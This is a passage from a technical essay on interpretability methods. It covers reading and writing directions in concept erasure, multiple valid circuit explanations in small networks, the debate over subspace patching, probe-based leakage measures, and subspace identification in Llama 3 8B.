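Each reader recovers its own feature perfectly and is unaffected by the other feature, yet a₁ and b₁ are 84 degrees apart. The two writing directions belong to different features but are only 26 degrees apart.

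Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are independent and we want to erase z₁:

| Edit | First reader receives | Second reader receives | Can a new probe read z₁? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | z₁ | z₂ | Yes, exactly |
| Orthogonal removal of a₁ | −0.9z₂ | z₂ | No |
| Orthogonal removal of b₁ | 0 | z₂ − 0.9z₁ | Yes, exactly |
| Subtract a₁(b₁ · x) | 0 | z₂ | No |

Removing the reading direction, b₁, sets the first reader's output to zero, but the feature stays in the representation and now affects the second reader's output. Removing the writing direction, a₁, erases the feature, but the first reader's output then depends on the other feature. The only edit that avoids both side effects uses b₁ to calculate how much to subtract and then subtracts that amount along a₁.

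Part of the angle in this example comes from the weight of 3 that each reader gives the fourth coordinate, which has no effect because that coordinate is always zero. Training that penalizes large weights would tend to remove it. But the shortest reader that recovers z₁ exactly is still 64 degrees from a₁, because the writing directions share a large component that a reader has to cancel.

Limiting the lengths of the reading and writing vectors also limits the angle between them. If every vector has length at most γ, and the readers' error is at most ε for features between −1 and 1, Garg and colleagues prove that the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is at least (1 − ε)/γ². The example has γ² = 10 and no error, and its cosine is 0.1, the smallest the bound allows. If there is no error and γ = 1.2, the angle can't exceed about 46 degrees. If there is no error and γ = 1, each feature's reading and writing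 directions must coincide, and the directions for different features must be perpendicular. The lengths depend on the units of the features and, like a count of removed directions, on the choice of metric.

The theorem assumes that features combine linearly and that only a few are active in any input. It shows which arrangements are possible but is not based on measurements of a trained network. Having to store many features would not necessarily lead a network to avoid these arrangements, because Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed grows at the same rate as in their ordinary construction, with the logarithm of the number of features and the square of the number active at once. The constant is larger, however, and in their bound it grows with (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256 when λ = 3.

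The distinction also matters for sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few learned features. A sparse autoencoder has one set of weights for reading features and another for writing them. Garg and colleagues note that people have been unsure which set contains the true directions. In their framework, each feature has one direction for reading and one for writing.

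### Small networks with many explanations

In principle, we could find out what a network uses by checking every candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for networks small enough to check this way. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and then looked for explanations in two ways.

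In one search, Méloux and colleagues started from the network and listed every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' values, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.

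The other search began with an algorithm. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, for example as "at least one input is 1, and not both are". Méloux and colleagues took two such algorithms and tried to match each intermediate gate to a group of neurons. To test a match, they changed the gate's value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output. They found 159 matches that passed every test, not counting any contained in a broader match. Both algorithms had perfect matches, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

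When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit figures are undercounts because the experimenters skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

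They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each. Those layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be joined to all of the earlier layers to make a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

These counts combine several kinds of non-uniqueness. If one layer computes a gate and the next passes on the result, both layers can match that gate, and both matches are correct. Méloux and colleagues count these matches as incompatible because, in their view, an explanation specifies where the algorithm is. Matches with different algorithms are harder to reconcile, because they imply that the network computes different intermediate results.

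The task also makes the tests easy to pass. Apart from noise, XOR has only four inputs, so two wrong explanations have few chances to disagree. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. A language model handles vastly more inputs, which could reduce the number of explanations, but its vastly larger number of parts could increase it. The experiments can't determine which effect is larger, but they show that passing a strict causal test isn't enough to make an explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues also report that preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one.

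### The dispute over subspace patching

The searches above matched gates to groups of neurons. Researchers who study concepts more often use activation patching to test subspaces. They run a network on two inputs, copy part of the representation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes to match. In subspace patching, they copy only the component that lies in a chosen subspace.

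Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a subspace can pass this test without being the one the network uses. The patch may work by activating a dormant pathway, which can affect the output but normally carries nothing. It does this by taking information from a part of the representation that is disconnected from the output and writing it into the pathway.

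A small example shows how. Let a network represent a concept z, which is 1 or −1, as (z, 0, z), and let its output be twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the network normally relies on the third alone. Now patch a run with z = −1 using a run with z = 1, along one direction at a time:

| Direction patched | Representation afterwards | Output |
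|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1), the third coordinate | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1), the writing direction | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 2, 1), the reading direction | (−1, 0.8, −0.6) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

All four patches make the output exactly what it would have been if z had been 1. The last one uses the difference in the disconnected first coordinate to change the dormant second one, and leaves the third unchanged. Patching the first or second coordinate alone would not change the output.

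Infinitely many other directions would work as well. Suppose the reader's weights are w, the two representations differ by Δ, and the patched direction is a unit vector v. The patch changes the output by (w · v)(v · Δ), and it succeeds completely if this equals w · Δ. The reading and writing directions always satisfy this equation, but it is only one constraint on v, which has 767 free parameters in BERT's 768 dimensions.

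Makelov and colleagues report such effects in language models, including on a task where the model must finish a sentence with the right person's name. They also show that the problem extends to editing facts by changing a model's weights, since an edit can work through a dormant pathway even if the fact was never stored in the edited weights. They ask what further evidence would show that a patched subspace is faithful to the network's own computation, rather than concluding that subspace patching is useless.

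Wu and colleagues defend distributed alignment search in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). The method uses gradient descent to find a subspace where patching changes the model's output as a proposed algorithm predicts. They argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. A test based on the definition could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions observed in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces.

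The example gives some support to the worry about definitions. Patching the reading direction also puts a nonzero value in the dormant coordinate, yet few people would call that direction an illusion, since the output is computed from it. So a patch that produces an unusual representation isn't necessarily misleading.

Méloux and colleagues think the two sides disagree because they want different things from an explanation. A subspace found by alignment search can still predict and control behaviour, which is enough for some purposes. That is reasonable if the aim is only to control the output on inputs like those tested. On other inputs, patching the four directions can have different effects. Suppose new inputs use the second coordinate for another feature, and the two runs differ by 1 in that feature. Patching the third coordinate or the writing direction still changes the output by 2,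 the amount due to z. Patching (1, 1, 0) changes it by 3, and patching the reading direction changes it by 4, because both patches also transfer some or all of the difference in the other feature. The choice of subspace can therefore matter even when the only aim is control.

These new inputs still don't separate the third coordinate from the writing direction. That would take inputs on which the first and third coordinates differ. If the network never receives any, we can't tell from any record of its ordinary behaviour whether z is "in" the third coordinate or in both.

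### A mechanism and the only mechanism

Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that nobody can test whether a network treats sentiment and topic separately without examples in which one changes and the other doesn't. They object to calling a component "the" refusal mechanism because it can be sufficient without being necessary or unique. It is sufficient if patching it changes the output, and necessary if the output for a given input would have been different without it. Showing that it is unique also requires ruling out the alternatives.

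In the chain, patching any link changes the output and erasing any link disables it, so every link is both sufficient and necessary, and none is unique. In the network with a backup copy, replacing x₁ changes the prediction, but setting it to zero doesn't change accuracy. Joshi and colleagues endorse a suggestion to test both whether putting a component from a normal run into a damaged run restores the behaviour and whether putting a damaged component into a normal run destroys it. Running both tests would show that x₁ has some kind of substitute, but would not reveal the other links of a chain.

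A researcher who claims uniqueness has to specify the alternatives. The uniqueness result for exact erasure considers only orthogonal projections. Méloux and colleagues could test uniqueness among circuits because they could list the circuits. Nobody can list the circuits in a large language model, and Joshi and colleagues concede that even showing a component is necessary is exceptionally difficult in practice, because it depends on a causal model that specifies what stays fixed when the component is removed.

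Their answer to the pragmatic position is that methods that work in one setting often fail in another. For instance, edits to a model's knowledge can revert when someone paraphrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of data. Knowing which explanations the evidence leaves open helps predict such failures. They also suggest that different tasks need different levels of precision. Steering may require only the right subspace as a whole, while editing a particular piece of knowledge may require the individual directions within it.

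### Measuring what a subspace contains

If we can't prove that a subspace is the only one, we can at least measure how much of the concept lies inside and outside it. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measures, all based on linear probes:

- Retention is how accurately a probe can predict the concept from the subspace.
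- Leakage is how accurately a probe can predict it from what remains after removing the subspace.
- Purity is the error rate of a probe that predicts another concept from the subspace.
- Interference is the error rate for that other concept after removing the subspace.

High retention and low leakage mean the subspace contains the concept, and high purity and low interference mean it is disentangled from the other concept. Naowarat and colleagues fit the subspace on one set of data, train the probes on a second and test them on a third.

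They applied the measures to HuBERT, a speech model with 768-dimensional representations, using audiobook recordings. The concepts were the speech sound at each moment (one of 39) and the speaker's identity. They found the subspaces using recordings of 40 speakers, then trained and tested the probes on recordings of 40 others. Given the whole representation, a probe identified the sound correctly 87.8 per cent of the time and the speaker 79.9 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common class would be correct 7.8 per cent of the time for sounds and 2.7 per cent for speakers.

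| How the subspace was found | Sounds: retention | Sounds: leakage | Speakers: retention | Speakers: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a logistic probe | 87.0% | 85.6% | 47.3% | 63.0% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 82.5% | 86.0% | 48.8% | 63.6% |
| Cross-covariance | 76.6% | 29.6% | 18.0% | 54.4% |
| LEACE | 82.6% | 29.6% | 48.9% | 54.4% |
| Random directions | 57.9% | 87.6% | 7.5% | 77.4% |

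LEACE matches linear discriminant analysis almost exactly on retention and the cross-covariance method exactly on leakage, because it uses different subspaces for reading and writing. It reads with the subspace that discriminant analysis finds, which contains the directions that best separate the classes relative to the variation within them. Least-squares probe weights span the same subspace. LEACE removes the mean-difference subspace, which the cross-covariance method uses for both reading and removal. It gets the better of the two methods' scores on each measure by combining their subspaces rather than by finding a better one.

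Information about sounds and information about speakers were well separated. Removing the subspace for sounds with LEACE raised the error in identifying speakers only from 20.1 to 21.2 per cent, and removing the subspace for speakers raised the error in identifying sounds from 12.2 to 12.5 per cent.

LEACE guarantees no leakage on the data used to fit it, but here it was fitted to different speakers from those used to train the probes, and leakage was still far above chance. The sound classes were the same for both groups, but people's average vowels and consonants differ. When the concept was speaker identity, the classes changed too. The mean differences between 40 speakers span at most 39 dimensions, and there is no reason for another 40 speakers to differ only along those dimensions. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE to the recordings used to train the probes, speaker leakage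 fell to chance.

With 40 dimensions, fitting the subspace to 1,172 speakers instead of 40 lowered speaker leakage to 39.7 per cent. With 500 dimensions, leakage fell to 6.9 per cent, but the subspace was no longer specific to speakers. A probe could identify about 70 per cent of sounds from the subspace, and 83 per cent from what remained after removing it. For a concept with an open-ended set of classes, such as speakers, faces or languages, the subspace therefore depends on both the network and how many examples of the concept the experimenter has collected.

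Naowarat and colleagues also tested gender in BERT's representations of biographies. Retention was 99.3 per cent for both the probe weights and LEACE, but leakage was 98.7 per cent for the probe weights and 58.6 per cent for LEACE, where guessing would score 53.5 per cent. They infer that BERT's representations may contain redundant information about gender, so that more than one subspace can have high retention.

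However, leakage can show that information lies outside a subspace, but not how many times the network stored it. In the earlier two-variable example, the network stores S only once, yet the probe direction has a leakage of 65 per cent. Leakage can also be low when there is more than one copy. With two noisy copies of Z, the direction (1, 1) has a retention of 92 per cent and leakage at chance, which looks like perfect containment, while the axis of either copy has 84 per cent retention and 84 per cent leakage.

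All four measures use newly trained probes, so they don't show what the network itself uses. They also assume labelled classes, linear structure and a concept that is easy to decode from the full representation. If the concept is hard to decode, a subspace can have low leakage just because there was little to find.

### Identifying a subspace from several tasks

A more ambitious approach is to find conditions under which the data allow only one subspace. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a family of related tasks. The paper studies in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, such as a list of countries and their capitals.

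In their model, every task computes a label from a high-dimensional input x, but all the tasks depend on x only through the same r-dimensional subspace. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the label in task t is

y = (Uβₜ) · x + noise,

where the r numbers in βₜ distinguish one task from another. Let Λ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which have mean zero. The average of x times y in task t is then ΛUβₜ. Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ gives Uβₜ, a vector in the subspace. One task yields one such vector. If r of the tasks have linearly independent coefficients, their vectors span the whole subspace, so no other subspace fits.

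For example, suppose all the tasks depend on a horizontal plane in three dimensions. A task with coefficients (1, 0, 0) identifies one line in the plane, and a task with coefficients (2, 0, 0) identifies the same line. Adding a task with coefficients (1, 1, 0) identifies the whole plane. The data still don't determine which direction in the plane is the first coordinate and which is the second, because rotating the axes within the plane and adjusting the coefficients to match leaves every prediction the same. The subspace is therefore said to be identified up to rotation. Pooling the tasks without recording which task each example came from can lose the information about the plane, because the coefficients may average to zero.

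The result assumes that the labels are linear in the input, that the noise is uncorrelated with the input, that Λ is known and has an inverse, and that the tasks are varied enough. Méloux and colleagues' finding that networks trained on more gates had fewer explanations is consistent with this result, although it concerns a different kind of explanation.

The theorem identifies a reading subspace, because multiplying a covariance by Λ⁻¹ gives the weights of a least-squares probe. In the two-variable example with S as the label, this subspace is the probe direction, which is the wrong one to remove. The subspace is unique only because the question specifies how the labels depend on the representation, and a network's later layers may depend on it differently. Tang and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't prove how a transformer works inside, and they treat the network's use of such a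 subspace as a hypothesis to test.

They tested it on Llama 3 8B, using 34 relations such as country to capital. Each prompt contained 12 examples followed by a question. They compared normal prompts with ones in which they had broken the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. At layer 30, near the end of the network, they found a 73-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream and copied only the activations in that subspace from the normal run into the run with the broken relation.

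| What was copied at layer 30 | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Everything | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Normal prompt, no patch | 66.0% | 100% |

In another test, they copied the subspace from a prompt about a different relation. The model's answer switched to that relation in 58.8 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3 per cent for one estimated from unrelated relations. The last two rates were about the same as with no patch.

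This is strong evidence that the subspace is sufficient for much of the behaviour, and the controls show that few subspaces of this size would do as well by chance. It's weaker evidence that the network uses this subspace and no other. For a linear reader, the effects of patching a subspace and its perpendicular complement add up to the effect of patching everything, so if the subspace recovers the whole gap, the other 4,023 dimensions must recover none of it. Patching the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) in the earlier example would give exactly this result. The later layers of Llama aren't linear, so the failure of the other dimensions there isn't purely automatic, but it's weaker evidence of uniqueness than it seems.

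The experiment also departs from the theorem because Tang and colleagues took the main directions of the cross-covariance between the representations and the targets without multiplying by Λ⁻¹. This gives the theorem's subspace only under special conditions, such as when the representations vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, the result is closer to a writing subspace, which is arguably a better choice for a patch.

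Layer 30 is late enough that the network may already have computed the answer, so a subspace chosen for its covariance with the targets may carry the answer instead of the relation. The output depends on both, so patching either would change it. The swaps between relations used entities that take part in both relations, so copying the answer would have the same result as copying the relation. Copying the subspace between prompts about different countries would distinguish the two cases. A patch from a "capital of" prompt about France into a prompt about Japan should make the model answer "Tokyo" if the subspace carries the relation and "Paris" if it carries the answer.
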